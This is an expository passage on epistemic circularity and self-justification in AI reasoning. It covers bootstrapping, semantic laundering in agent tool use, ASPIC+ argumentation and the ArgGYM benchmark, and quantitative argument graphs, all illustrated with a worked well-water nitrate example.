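A system that has run out of documents to cite might defend a leaf by saying that it reads documents accurately. The obvious evidence for this is a track record, but Alston uses the example of sense perception to show how such evidence can be circular. Someone lists many occasions on which they looked and believed there was a tree in front of them, and records whether there was one. If 97% of these beliefs turn out to be true, they conclude that perception is reliable. But they checked the beliefs by looking, so they relied on perception to show that perception is reliable.

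An argument that relies on perception to show that perception is reliable is epistemically circular, meaning that the user's beliefs in its premises are justified only if its conclusion is true. The user needn't have any opinion about the conclusion, as long as they depend on the source whose reliability is in question. This differs from the ordinary fault of using a conclusion to prove itself, which Goldman (2003), in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, calls premise circularity, because the conclusion that perception is reliable doesn't appear among the premises.

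The best-known case is Jonathan Vogel's. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. Each day she reads the gauge, believes what it shows, and notes that the reading matches the level in the tank. After ten days she concludes from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because reliabilism seems to make each of Roxanne's steps legitimate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports Stewart Cohen's argument that the problem affects any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before the user knows that the source is reliable.

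Requiring the user to know beforehand that a source is reliable creates a different problem. To learn this, the user has to know that some of what the source delivers is true. That takes either the same source or another one, whose reliability the user must also know beforehand. Since nobody has infinitely many sources, the user eventually has to return to one already used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no completely satisfactory solution.

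*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) offers a diagnosis that is easier to put into practice. A gauge that chose at random among five possible readings would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million times. So if Roxanne were entitled to her daily beliefs about the tank, she would have overwhelming evidence that the gauge works. Barnett concludes that she wasn't entitled to them. On his account, her mistake was to trust a questionable source at all, and using the source to assess itself is one case of that mistake.

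He proposes that confidence in a source's answer should equal its expected reliability, provided there is no other reason to favour one answer over another. The expected reliability is the average of the source's possible reliabilities, weighted by how probable each is. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a probability of 0.7 that the system reads laboratory reports reliably, meaning that it correctly answers 95% of yes-or-no questions about them. Otherwise it is unreliable and gets 50% right. Its expected reliability is then:

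0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

The farmer should be 81.5% confident in an answer of this kind. Now the system checks itself. It reads each report again, compares the new answer with the old one, and always finds that they agree. An unreliable system would pass this test too. For example, it might confuse figures for nitrate with figures for nitrogen in exactly the same way each time. The probability of agreement is 1 in either case, so by Bayes' theorem:

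P(reliable | agreement) = (1 × 0.7) / (1 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3) = 0.7

A thousand repetitions would leave the figure at 0.7. Suppose instead that someone else has prepared a key with the correct answers for ten reports, and that the system gets all ten right. If its errors are independent, a reliable system does this with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Then:

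P(reliable | ten right) = (0.95¹⁰ × 0.7) / (0.95¹⁰ × 0.7 + 0.5¹⁰ × 0.3) ≈ 0.999

The test against the key is informative because the system could have done badly. Seven right answers out of ten would have lowered the probability from 0.7 to about 0.17. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls an inquiry a "no-lose investigation" if it could support a claim but the investigator knows in advance that it can't count against the claim. In his example, a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he is and convincing inventions if he isn't. The king can't learn anything from the stories, even if every one of them is true. A designer can ask of any self-check which result would lower confidence in the system, because the check is worthless if no result would.

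A self-check provides some evidence of reliability if it can fail. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. If each islander is equally likely to be either, an islander's statement that he is a knight raises the probability that he is one from 1/2 to 2/3, while his statement that a neighbour is a knight raises the probability for the neighbour to 3/4. His statement about himself is weaker evidence because a fool who is wrong about himself always errs by claiming to be a knight. For the system in the well case, a claim to be reliable would raise the 0.7 to about 0.82, but only if the system judged its own reliability as accurately as it answers other questions. If it would claim to be reliable whether or not it was, the claim provides no evidence.

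Alston defends some circular arguments. He argues that if perception can justify beliefs before anyone has justified trusting perception, a track record based on perception can support the conclusion that perception is reliable. But such an argument can't rationally persuade anyone who really doubts perception, and he later conceded that crystal-ball gazing could pass the same test if it happened to be reliable. The defence is also of little use to an AI system, because it concerns basic sources, for which every otherwise convincing argument has to rely on the source itself. A program that reads laboratory reports isn't basic in this sense, because people can easily test it by reading the reports themselves, whereas they probably can't test perception without perceiving something.

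### Three checks on an argument graph

A program can apply some of these limits as rules to an argument graph, a set of arguments or claims linked by support and attack.

The simplest rule forbids loops of support. A program follows the support links from each claim and reports a loop if it returns to that claim. This check would catch a system that defends the log by citing its own summary of the log. However, it would miss the same loop if one box in the graph contained "the log is accurate" and another "the dates in the log are right", because the program would treat them as different claims. It would also miss epistemic circularity, as in Roxanne's argument, which has no loop because each premise concerns one day's reading and none asserts that the gauge is reliable.

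The rule can also reject good arguments. The log and the courier's receipt may each make the other more credible, which is fine if both also have support from elsewhere. Goldman discusses an argument that uses "Either ants spit or it is not the case that ants spit" to prove itself. He suggests that an argument is circular only relative to a particular way of deriving its conclusion, and this conclusion can be derived without premises. A better rule would therefore have the program remove the links that form a loop and check whether each claim in the loop still has support.

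A further rule requires each leaf to record an origin outside the system's own assertions, such as a document, a measurement, a calculation or something the user said. "The laboratory is accredited" would fail if the model had only written it, and would pass with a link to the accreditation register. But an outside origin doesn't make a leaf true or relevant. The log is a real document, though its date may be the date the sample reached the laboratory. The system might also save its own summary to a file and later retrieve it as a document. The rule is sometimes too strict as well. A model is probably right that nitrate has no taste, even if it can't identify its source. One remedy is to admit such leaves but cap their confidence at the model's accuracy on similar questions with independently verified answers.

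The last rule forbids counting one source twice. Suppose again that one laboratory's report of a level below the limit, with a likelihood ratio of 19, has raised the farmer's confidence from 50% to 95%. A second report of the same result, from an equally accurate laboratory that makes its errors independently, multiplies the odds by 19 again:

19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or about 99.7%

If the second report is a county web page that copies the first, it would exist whether or not the first was right. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the farmer's confidence should stay at 95%. A program that missed the duplication would overstate the support for the claim, for instance by giving it a higher score. Programs can catch simple duplicates by tracing each leaf to its origin and merging leaves that share the same origin.

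Many sources are only partly independent. Suppose both laboratories test water from the same bottle, and that if the first wrongly reports a level below the limit, the second has a 50% chance of making the same mistake. If the well is within the limit, the second laboratory still has a 95% chance of reporting that it is. The second report's likelihood ratio is now 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, and the farmer's confidence rises only to about 97%. The two reports have different authors and reference numbers, so a program that compared origins would probably count them as separate. Two language models that learned from much of the same text could share mistakes in a similar way. Titelbaum notes that writers on bootstrapping often call for an independent check, such as a dipstick in Roxanne's tank, but say very little about what makes a check independent. The likelihood ratio gives a usable answer, because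 it measures how strongly a new report should affect the confidence of someone who already knows the earlier ones. Estimating it requires knowing how the sources work, and the graph may not contain that information.

### Semantic laundering

The rule about the system's own word is especially easy to evade in AI agents, in which a language model works on a task by calling tools such as a database search or a calculator. The agent's software commonly treats whatever a tool returns as an observation, but Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) point out in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that the tool may be another language model. An agent working on the well might call a tool named "water safety expert" and receive the reply "low risk". The reply is a second model's guess, but the agent would use it like a laboratory reading.

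Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. A claim with weak support passes through an interface that the system trusts and comes out with high standing, although nothing along the way has added to its support. They write the warrant of a claim P, meaning what entitles a system to accept it, as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

O is the set of observations that P rests on, and I is the set of rules that lead from those observations to P. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds new observations or new validated rules, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Passing text through a tool does neither by itself. (A language model's proof can gain warrant from a proof checker, because the checker applies validated rules to it.)

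Romanchuk and Bondar's main result is a "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing". It assumes that the architecture treats the agent's claims and the tools' outputs as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets claims generated by language models influence which claims it asserts. If an agent generates a claim and sends it to a second model wrapped as a tool, the second model's reply becomes an observation. That observation is then used to decide whether the agent may assert the original claim, so one piece of generated text licenses another. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a better model wouldn't help, because even an ideal one produces propositions rather than observations. They also conclude that having one language model judge another is "structurally unsound" unless the architecture distinguishes between kinds of source.

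Their remedy is to label every tool as an observer, a computation or a generator. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, returns information about the world. A computation, such as sorting, transforms existing observations by fixed rules. A generator, such as a language model, produces new propositions, which the system must never record as observations.

The labels are a sensible precaution and take little effort, but the theorem establishes less than its name suggests. Its assumptions already allow generated text to serve as evidence for generated text, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. One model can also influence another's claim without circularity. The proof describes both models as the same "epistemic process", but they may make different mistakes. Suppose the second model, when tested against an external answer key, judges such claims correctly 80% of the time,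 whether they are true or false, and its errors are independent of the first model's. Its agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise a probability of 50% to 80%. Romanchuk and Bondar's definition can allow for this, since the test results are new observations, but their sample code does not, because it rates every generator's output as weak.

The code also treats observers as more reliable than they are. A database query returns what somebody entered, although Romanchuk and Bondar write that it returns the actual state of the external world. The laboratory's log is a database, and the farmer's question is what its date column records. A database may also contain text that a language model wrote. A label on the tool would not show this, so the system has to track where each item came from. Romanchuk and Bondar present an argument about architecture and report no experiments,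 so it remains unclear how often laundering leads agents to wrong conclusions.

### Accessible reasons and connections to the world

Romanchuk and Bondar reject internalism about justification, which *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* describes as the view that the reasons that justify a belief must be cognitively accessible to the believer. They hold that a claim's warrant depends only on its connection to observations and admissible rules, and that coherence, confidence and the quality of the argument are not enough.

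Internalists can accept much of this. "Another model told me so" is an accessible reason, but a poor one for someone with no grounds to trust that model. The disagreement arises in cases that have either accessibility or a connection to the world, but not both. Suppose that an accurate sensor in the well reads 6 mg/L, but nobody has a record of its calibration or any other reason to trust it. Romanchuk and Bondar would count the reading as an observation that can support the conclusion. A reliabilist would probably agree. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* describes a version of reliabilism on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no defeaters for it. An internalist would say that the system isn't yet justified, because it has no accessible reason to trust the sensor.

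Now suppose the laboratory accidentally swapped two bottles and nobody noticed. The farmer has read the report, the accreditation and the log, which are all in order. An internalist would say the farmer is justified in believing the well is within the limit. On Romanchuk and Bondar's account, the belief has no warrant because the chain of reasons doesn't lead back to any observation of this well, and improving the argument can't change that.

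The two views therefore set different limits on self-justification. On Romanchuk and Bondar's view, a system that states its reasons can reveal whatever warrant its conclusion already has, but cannot add to it. Stating the reasons is still valuable because an auditor can follow the chain and find where an observation is missing.

On the internalist view, stating reasons can create justification, because it gives the reader access to them. A farmer who has read the report and checked the log is in a better position than one who has only heard "your water is fine", even if the system was equally reliable in both cases. Lumer, in *The Epistemological Theory of Argument*, adds that people who remember their reasons can tell which other beliefs depend on one they have given up. But Goldman warns that a speaker's justification may not transfer to every hearer. If the system can open the log and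 the farmer can't, the farmer has to trust the system about what the log contains. An internalist should therefore want the system to show the farmer the log entry itself, with the heading above the date. Romanchuk and Bondar should want this too, because the heading would show what the date records.

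## Representing arguments formally and working out which conclusions stand

Once the system has shown the farmer the log entry, the exchange contains three arguments: the system's argument that the well is within the limit, the farmer's objection about the flood, and the system's reply about the log. Most people can see how three arguments affect one another, but fifty would be much harder. Even for three, a program needs an exact rule for working out from an argument graph which arguments to accept. Researchers in formal argumentation call such a rule a semantics.

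### Arguments and attacks

Much of this research builds on a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which ignores everything about arguments except which ones attack which. A Dung framework is a pair (A, C), where A is a set of arguments and C is a set of ordered pairs of them. The pair (X, Y) belongs to C when X attacks Y. For the well, A contains:

- Report argument: the laboratory report gives 6 mg/L, so the well is within the limit.
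- Objection: the sample dates from before the flood, so the report no longer shows the level in the well.
- Reply: the log gives a later date, so the sample does not date from before the flood.

Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, restate Dung's definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A complete extension is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and contains everything it defends. The smallest complete extension is the grounded extension, which a program can find by labelling the arguments:

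1. Label an argument "in" if all its attackers are "out". An argument without attackers qualifies immediately.
2. Label an argument "out" if at least one of its attackers is "in".
3. Repeat both steps until neither adds a label, then label whatever remains "undecided".

The arguments labelled "in" form the grounded extension. Suppose the reply attacks the objection and the objection attacks the report argument. The reply has no attackers, so it is in. The objection is therefore out, and the report argument, which has no other attacker, is in.

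In this graph, the log counts as evidence against the farmer's memory but not the other way round. But if the farmer remembers correctly, the log's date is misleading, so the objection should also attack the reply. Every argument then has an attacker, so the labelling can't start and all three arguments stay undecided.

Other semantics can accept more arguments. A preferred extension is a complete extension that no larger one contains. Here, one preferred extension contains only the objection, and the other contains the reply and the report argument. An argument is sceptically justified if it belongs to every preferred extension, and credulously justified if it belongs to at least one. The report argument is only credulously justified. If a system accepted it and told the farmer that the water is within the limit, the farmer would have a poor reason to drink it, because the conclusion follows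 on only one of two coherent views.

Grounded semantics can also be too cautious. Suppose two laboratory workers disagree about whether they took the sample on the Monday or the Tuesday after the flood, and everyone trusts both of them over the farmer's memory. Their arguments attack each other, and both attack the objection. The objection fails whichever worker is right, so the report argument belongs to both preferred extensions. But grounded semantics leaves the report argument undecided because it accepts neither worker's argument.

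### Opening up the arguments with ASPIC+

A Dung framework shows that the objection attacks the report argument, but not which part of that argument is in doubt. ASPIC+ also represents the argument's parts. Modgil and Prakken describe it as a framework for specifying systems, so designers choose their own language and rules. Here is one way to set up the well case.

| Element | In the well case |
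|---|---|
| Axioms | The farmer remembers the sampling as coming before the flood. The log gives a date after the flood. |
| Ordinary premise | The laboratory's report for this well gives 6 mg/L. |
| Report rule | The report gives 6 mg/L ⇒ the well is at 6 mg/L |
| Memory rule | The farmer remembers the sampling as coming before the flood ⇒ the sample dates from before the flood |
| Log rule | The log gives a date after the flood ⇒ the sample does not date from before the flood |
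| Flood rule | The sample dates from before the flood ⇒ the report rule does not apply |
| Strict rule | The well is at 6 mg/L → the well is within the limit |

Axioms and ordinary premises make up the knowledge base. Nobody can attack an axiom, so the only axioms here are that the memory and the log entry exist, not that either is correct. Anyone who accepts the left side of a strict rule (→) must accept the right side whatever else they learn. For a defeasible rule (⇒), they must accept the right side unless there is a good reason not to. Each defeasible rule has a name, so that the conclusion of another argument can be that the rule does not apply.

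An argument is a tree built by applying rules one after another, starting from the knowledge base. Each stage of the tree is a sub-argument. One argument attacks another if its final conclusion conflicts with a fallible part of the other: an ordinary premise (undermining), the conclusion of a defeasible rule (rebutting) or the use of a defeasible rule (undercutting). Here the memory argument and the log argument rebut each other, and the flood rule undercuts the report rule.

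The system's reply counted as undermining when the objection's claim that the sample dated from before the flood was an unsupported premise. Now that the objection includes the farmer's memory as a reason for that claim, the same reply is a rebuttal.

Modgil and Prakken call a successful attack a "defeat". Undercutting attacks always succeed. When the conflict is between a statement and its negation, a rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the sub-argument it targets is strictly preferred to the attacker. The program then builds a Dung framework from the defeats and labels it.

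If neither the memory nor the log is preferred, the two arguments defeat each other and both stay undecided. The objection depends on the memory argument, so it is undecided too. The report argument and the claim that the well is within the limit are therefore undecided.

If the log argument is preferred, the memory argument no longer defeats it. The log argument is in, the memory argument and the objection are out, and the program accepts the claim. If the memory argument is preferred, the objection is in and the report argument is out. The program then has no accepted argument for or against the claim, which is the right result when the only evidence has been defeated.

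To restore the report argument, the system has to answer the farmer's objection, and ranking laboratory reports above memories doesn't do that. Modgil and Prakken hold that an undercutting argument already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so a preference between the arguments shouldn't override it. The system's own reply can be undercut in the same way. If the heading in the log turns out to be "date received", the log rule is undercut and the farmer's objection stands again, however highly the system ranks the log.

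### Weakest link and last link

Preferences between arguments usually come from rankings of their rules and premises. Under the last-link principle, a program compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, or the ordinary premises if neither argument has a defeasible rule. Under the weakest-link principle, it compares all the defeasible rules and ordinary premises.

Either way it may have to compare two sets, Γ and Γ′. Γ is weaker on the "elitist" comparison if at least one of its elements ranks below every element of Γ′, and on the "democratic" comparison if each of its elements ranks below at least one element of Γ′.

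These choices can reverse the result. Suppose the log is handwritten and the system has only a photograph of it. The log argument then needs an extra rule for inferring the date given in the log from what the software reads in the photograph. Suppose also that this reading rule ranks lowest, the memory rule next and the log rule highest, and that the photograph's existence is an axiom.

| Principle | Comparison | Preferred argument | The claim |
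|---|---|---|---|
| Last link | Memory rule against log rule | Log | Accepted |
| Weakest link, elitist | The reading rule ranks below the memory rule | Memory | Not accepted |
| Weakest link, democratic | The memory rule ranks below the log rule | Log | Accepted |

For evidence about facts, the elitist weakest-link result seems the most sensible, because a reliable log doesn't help if the software has misread the date.

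ASPIC+ takes the rankings as given. Modgil and Prakken mention that they might come from priorities between laws or the reliability of sources, and refer to work in which preferences are themselves the conclusions of arguments. A system that justifies its conclusions needs something like that, because in the well case the preference alone turns an undecided claim into an accepted one. The system could produce any answer in such a conflict by ranking the evidence for that answer first. It should state the preference with a reason that the farmer can dispute, such as that the log dates from the day itself while the memory is several months old.

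### Rationality postulates

Labelling a graph correctly doesn't guarantee sensible conclusions, because the graph itself may leave out attacks. Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed conditions, known as rationality postulates, that the accepted conclusions should satisfy. Modgil and Prakken prove four properties of this kind for ASPIC+:

- Sub-argument closure: if the system accepts an argument, it accepts all the sub-arguments.
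- Closure under strict rules: the system accepts whatever follows by strict rules from conclusions it accepts.
- Direct consistency: no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

Suppose one laboratory reports 6 mg/L and another reports 14. A designer writes two defeasible rules, which lead to "the well is at 6" and "the well is at 14", and two strict rules:

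the well is at 6 → the well is within the limit

the well is at 14 → the well is not within the limit

The final conclusions contradict each other, but both come from strict rules, so neither argument can rebut the other. Nothing in the program's input rules out a well being at 6 and 14 at once. The program therefore finds no attacks and accepts both that the well is within the limit and that it isn't.

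Repairing this by letting arguments attack the conclusions of strict rules makes the two final conclusions undecided, but "the well is at 6" and "the well is at 14" still have no attackers, so the program accepts both. It then accepts that the level is 6 but not that the well is within the limit, which violates closure under strict rules, and indirect consistency fails as well.

The standard repair is transposition, which adds the reversed form of each strict rule:

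the well is not within the limit → the well is not at 6

the well is within the limit → the well is not at 14

Each laboratory's argument can now continue until it rebuts the other's defeasible step. If neither argument is preferred, both readings stay undecided, and so does the claim. Modgil and Prakken prove that the four postulates hold for every complete extension, including the grounded one, if the strict rules are closed under transposition, the axioms are consistent and a few other conditions are met. One of those other conditions concerns preferences, and the weakest-link and last-link orderings satisfy it.

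The proof also assumes that the program considers every argument it could build. Modgil and Prakken discuss an expert who argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a three-year-old who says that it isn't a Stradivarius. The child's attack fails because the expert is more reliable. The expert's argument doesn't attack the child's, because its final conclusion is about the price. If the graph contains only these two arguments, both stand. It also needs the expert's sub-argument that the violin is a Stradivarius, which defeats the child's argument. A language model that writes out only complete arguments could easily omit such sub-arguments, so a program should generate them automatically.

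Li, Oren and Parsons (2016) point out in *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* that the postulates concern the effects of strict rules and set no standard for conclusions drawn from defeasible ones. A theory can satisfy all four postulates even if it contains the rule "the water tastes fine ⇒ the nitrate level is low". Judging whether a defeasible rule should be in the theory requires critical questions and evidence about how often the rule is right.

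### Explicit assumptions and recorded reasons

In assumption-based argumentation, every attack is on an assumption. The designer would replace the defeasible report rule with one that always holds, "if the report gives 6 mg/L and nothing has changed the water since sampling, the well is at 6 mg/L", and mark the second condition as an assumption. The farmer's objection attacks that assumption. Modgil and Prakken cite an earlier result that this approach is a special case of ASPIC+, so the difference is partly one of presentation. Stating the assumption helps the farmer, who can read it without first having to think of an exception. However, the designer has to write down every such condition, and "nothing has changed the water" covers many possible changes.

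Justification logic makes the reasons themselves part of the logical language. The formula t : F means that t is a reason that justifies F. If u is a reason for "if F then G" and t is a reason for F, the logic combines them:

u : (F → G) and t : F give (u · t) : G

Let r be the reason for "the well is at 6 mg/L" and w the reason for "if the well is at 6 mg/L, it is within the limit". The conclusion that the well is within the limit then has the label w · r. If r later becomes doubtful, a program can find every conclusion that depends on it by searching the labels.

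The original justification logic dealt with mathematical proofs, which further information doesn't overturn. Pandžić (2022), in *A logic of defeasible argumentation*, adds defeasible reasons that can undercut and rebut one another. He argues that his logic covers every part of Toulmin's model except the qualifier, whereas ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation do not formalise warrants and backing. The difference matters if the farmer asks why a laboratory's reading should show the level in the well. In ASPIC+, someone can argue that the report rule does not apply, but the rule itself is taken as given. In Pandžić's logic, the rule has its own reason, which the system can state and the farmer can attack.

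### How well language models reason in ASPIC+

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in September, uses ASPIC+ as the common framework to test whether language models can do this reasoning themselves. It has 1,440 problems across twelve tasks, and an argumentation engine computes or checks the correct answers. A second, independently written engine agreed with the first on every claim's status across 11,400 evaluations.

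Six tasks concern analysis. A model has to translate a description into an ASPIC+ theory, recover the support behind an accepted claim, find where a rejected claim's support fails, give the status of claims under grounded semantics and then under other semantics, and predict which statuses an update will change. The other six concern construction. The model has to choose preferences that produce the requested statuses and build a counterargument with or without permission to add strict rules. It also has to overturn an accepted claim, rescue an attacked one, or do both at once.

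Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models, some at several levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of these models solved completely, each at its best overall setting.

| Model | All tasks | Translating a description | Diagnosing defeat | Grounded status | Effects of an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 99.2 | 57.5 | 61.7 | 86.7 |
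| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9 | 97.5 | 60.8 | 32.5 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 | 34.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39.2 | 34.2 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 15.8 | 5.0 |

The tests did not include Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. GPT-OSS is an OpenAI model with open weights, but its score is weak evidence of what OpenAI's strongest models can do.

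Diagnosing defeat is the task closest to telling the farmer why a conclusion no longer stands. The model must find every point where the claim's support fails, identify the argument responsible, and say whether it undermines, rebuts or undercuts. Some problems also include a counterattack that seems to save the claim but doesn't, and the model has to explain why. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 57.5% of these problems completely, although it averaged 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit. Its diagnoses were usually almost right, but one that correctly described two failed arguments and missed the flood would be useless to the farmer.

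Gemini 3.8 Flash also did better on last-link problems (92.9%) than on weakest-link ones (71.8%). These were separate sets of problems, so something other than the principle may explain part of the gap. To check this, Deveci and colleagues gave one small model 60 weakest-link status problems again under last-link, and its success rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. If weakest-link is the better principle for factual evidence, the lower scores under it are a concern.

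They then used the engine's verdicts to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. An answer earned full reward if it solved the whole problem, and failed answers could earn partial credit on four of the analysis tasks. On a separate set of 1,440 problems, complete success rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. The model also improved on problems more complex than any in its training, from 6.2% to 38.4%. Most of the gain came from construction, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, while success on analysis rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. These results come from a single training run on one model.

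That imbalance is a reason for caution about self-justification. Almost all the problems use meaningless symbols such as "ko9", and in the counterargument tasks the model may add its own rules. The engine checks whether the new rules produce the required result, but a rule about "ko9" is neither true nor false. One published solution adds a strict rule that makes an existing premise guarantee the opposite of the target claim, and another that makes the same premise block one of the theory's defeasible rules. In the well example, the first would be like adding the rule "if the laboratory keeps a log, the farmer's objection fails". Finding rules that would make a conclusion stand is useful for exploring a dispute, but a model that justifies its own conclusions also has to identify which rules are warranted.

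### Handing the conflicts to a solver

It makes sense to leave the statuses to a solver, which can compute them exactly. Under grounded semantics, deciding which arguments to accept takes only polynomial time once the graph exists. Deveci and colleagues describe one such system, LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang and colleagues published in 2026. A language model does the grounding, which means applying general rules to the particulars of the case, and carries out the reasoning steps. An ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts. In the well case, the model would produce the memory argument and the log argument, and the component would determine which one stands.

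Building every argument first can give the solver a graph exponentially larger than the set of rules. If a chain has twenty steps and each step has two alternative reasons, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, arguments for the final conclusion. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+* gives algorithms for the last-link principle that avoid building every argument.

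Fang and colleagues tested LLM-ASPIC+ on *BoardgameQA* (2023), whose problems contain facts, conflicting rules and preferences between the rules, with some background knowledge left unstated. This test no longer shows that a solver is necessary, because Qwen3.5-4B scored 92.8% without one, before any training on ArgGYM. The same model solved only about a fifth of the ArgGYM problems, so a solver is more likely to help with longer and more entangled conflicts.

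Once a solver handles the conflicts, translation becomes the main risk. Suppose the model writes "sampled before the flood" and "sampled after the flood" as two unrelated statements and omits the constraint that they exclude each other. The memory argument and the log argument then don't attack each other, so the solver correctly accepts both from the input it was given. The objection undercuts the report rule, and the claim is defeated however strong the log evidence is.

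A formal version also omits things that an ordinary sentence contains. The farmer might say, "I'm fairly sure they came before the flood, because the ground was still dry." The memory rule drops "fairly sure", which a graph with numerical strengths could partly keep, and the dry ground, which someone could check against weather records. "They came" might also refer to an earlier visit at which nobody took a sample. A model that translates the log's "date" has to choose between the date of sampling and the date of arrival, which is the question the farmer wants answered, and the resulting rules don't record that the word was ambiguous.

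ArgGYM gives some idea of how often translation goes wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced a theory that behaved correctly 99.2% of the time. GPT-OSS 120B did so only 14.2% of the time, although it scored 75.2 out of 100 with partial credit, so a translation can look mostly right and still give wrong answers. The descriptions were also easier to translate than real text, because Deveci and colleagues generated them from sentence templates and told the model which statuses a correct translation should produce for some of the claims. A farmer couldn't supply those statuses, because they are what the farmer wants to find out.

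*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) has the model translate problems into answer set programming, a language for reasoning with defaults and exceptions, and revise its programs in response to the solver's messages. The method worked without examples or hand-written knowledge on six benchmarks that included planning and non-monotonic reasoning. But the solver's messages can only reveal problems that show up when a program runs, so they would not catch a program that runs normally but treats the arrival date as the sampling date.

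*LOGicalThought* (2025) handles long documents such as guidelines by extracting a graph of the main relationships and a program of defeasible rules, then giving both to a language model to reason with. The model might account for something the rules left out, but nothing guarantees that its conclusion follows from them.

For a system that justifies its conclusions, it seems better to let the solver decide and show the user the translation. The system could turn each rule back into a sentence, such as "I am taking the date in the log to be the date when someone filled the bottle", and show the original wording beside it. The farmer could then object to the rule without knowing any logic.

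## Argument graphs built and weighed by language models

The rules written for ASPIC+ could not express the farmer's "fairly sure". A graph with numbers can represent some of that uncertainty, for example by giving the flood objection a strength of 0.6 instead of accepting or rejecting it. In several recent systems, a language model writes the arguments and chooses the numbers, and a fixed formula computes a verdict from them. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that most of the others build on, called an argumentative large language model, or ArgLLM, and used it to judge whether claims are true.

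An ArgLLM works in three stages:

1. The model writes arguments. One prompt asks for a short argument that supports the claim and another for one that attacks it. The model may reply "N/A" if it finds nothing convincing. At depth 1 the graph stops there. At depth 2 the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two arguments, which makes seven nodes including the claim.
2. The model scores the arguments. A prompt asks how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that an argument makes a compelling case for or against its parent, the node it points to. The reply is the argument's base score, its strength before anyone counts its own supporters and attackers.
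3. A formula computes the final strength of the claim. The ArgLLM answers "true" if this is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

### From base scores to a final strength

The graph is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), which consists of four parts:

⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩

A is a finite set of arguments, including the claim. R⁻ contains the pairs in which one argument attacks another, and R⁺ the pairs in which one supports another. No pair belongs to both. The function τ gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The program uses a gradual semantics, which gives every argument a final strength between 0 and 1 instead of labelling it "in", "out" or "undecided".

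ArgLLMs mainly use one called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It starts with the outermost arguments and works inwards to the claim. At each argument it combines the strengths of the supporters into one number, and does the same for the attackers:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

If there are none, the number is 0. Let s be the combined support, a the combined attack and b the argument's base score. The final strength is then:

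b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is at least a

b − b × (a − s), if a is greater than s

An argument's score rises from its base score part of the way to 1 when support outweighs attack, and falls part of the way to 0 when attack outweighs support.

Here is the well case with invented base scores. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5.

| Argument | Base score | Target | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
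| Log entry | 0.75 | Attacks the objection | 0.75 |
| Flood objection | 0.6 | Attacks the report | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Laboratory report | 0.8 | Supports the claim | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.68 |
| The well is within the limit | 0.5 | | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84 |

Without the log entry, the objection keeps its full score of 0.6, the report's score falls to 0.32 and the claim's falls to 0.66. If nobody had mentioned a flood, the claim would score 0.9.

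The objection attacks the report, so it can only remove the report's support, as an undercutting attack should. Even an objection of strength 1 would only bring the claim back to 0.5. At depth 1, however, every argument has to support or attack the claim itself, so an undercutting attack can become a rebutting one. If the objection has a base score of 0.9 and there is no log entry, the claim ends up at 0.54 when the objection attacks the report, but at 0.45 when it attacks the claim, and the ArgLLM then outputs "false".

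The cut-off at 0.5 has a similar effect, since a claim whose only evidence has lost all its strength ends at exactly 0.5 and is also judged "false". Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, instead use two cut-offs and answer "uncertain" for any strength between them.

DF-QuAD also counts a copied source as additional support. Suppose the system adds the county web page that repeats the laboratory's result as a second supporter, with the same base score, objection and reply. The two supporters, each with a strength of 0.68, combine to 1 − 0.32², or about 0.90, and the claim rises from 0.84 to about 0.95. The copy adds no evidence, so the program has to remove it before applying the formula.

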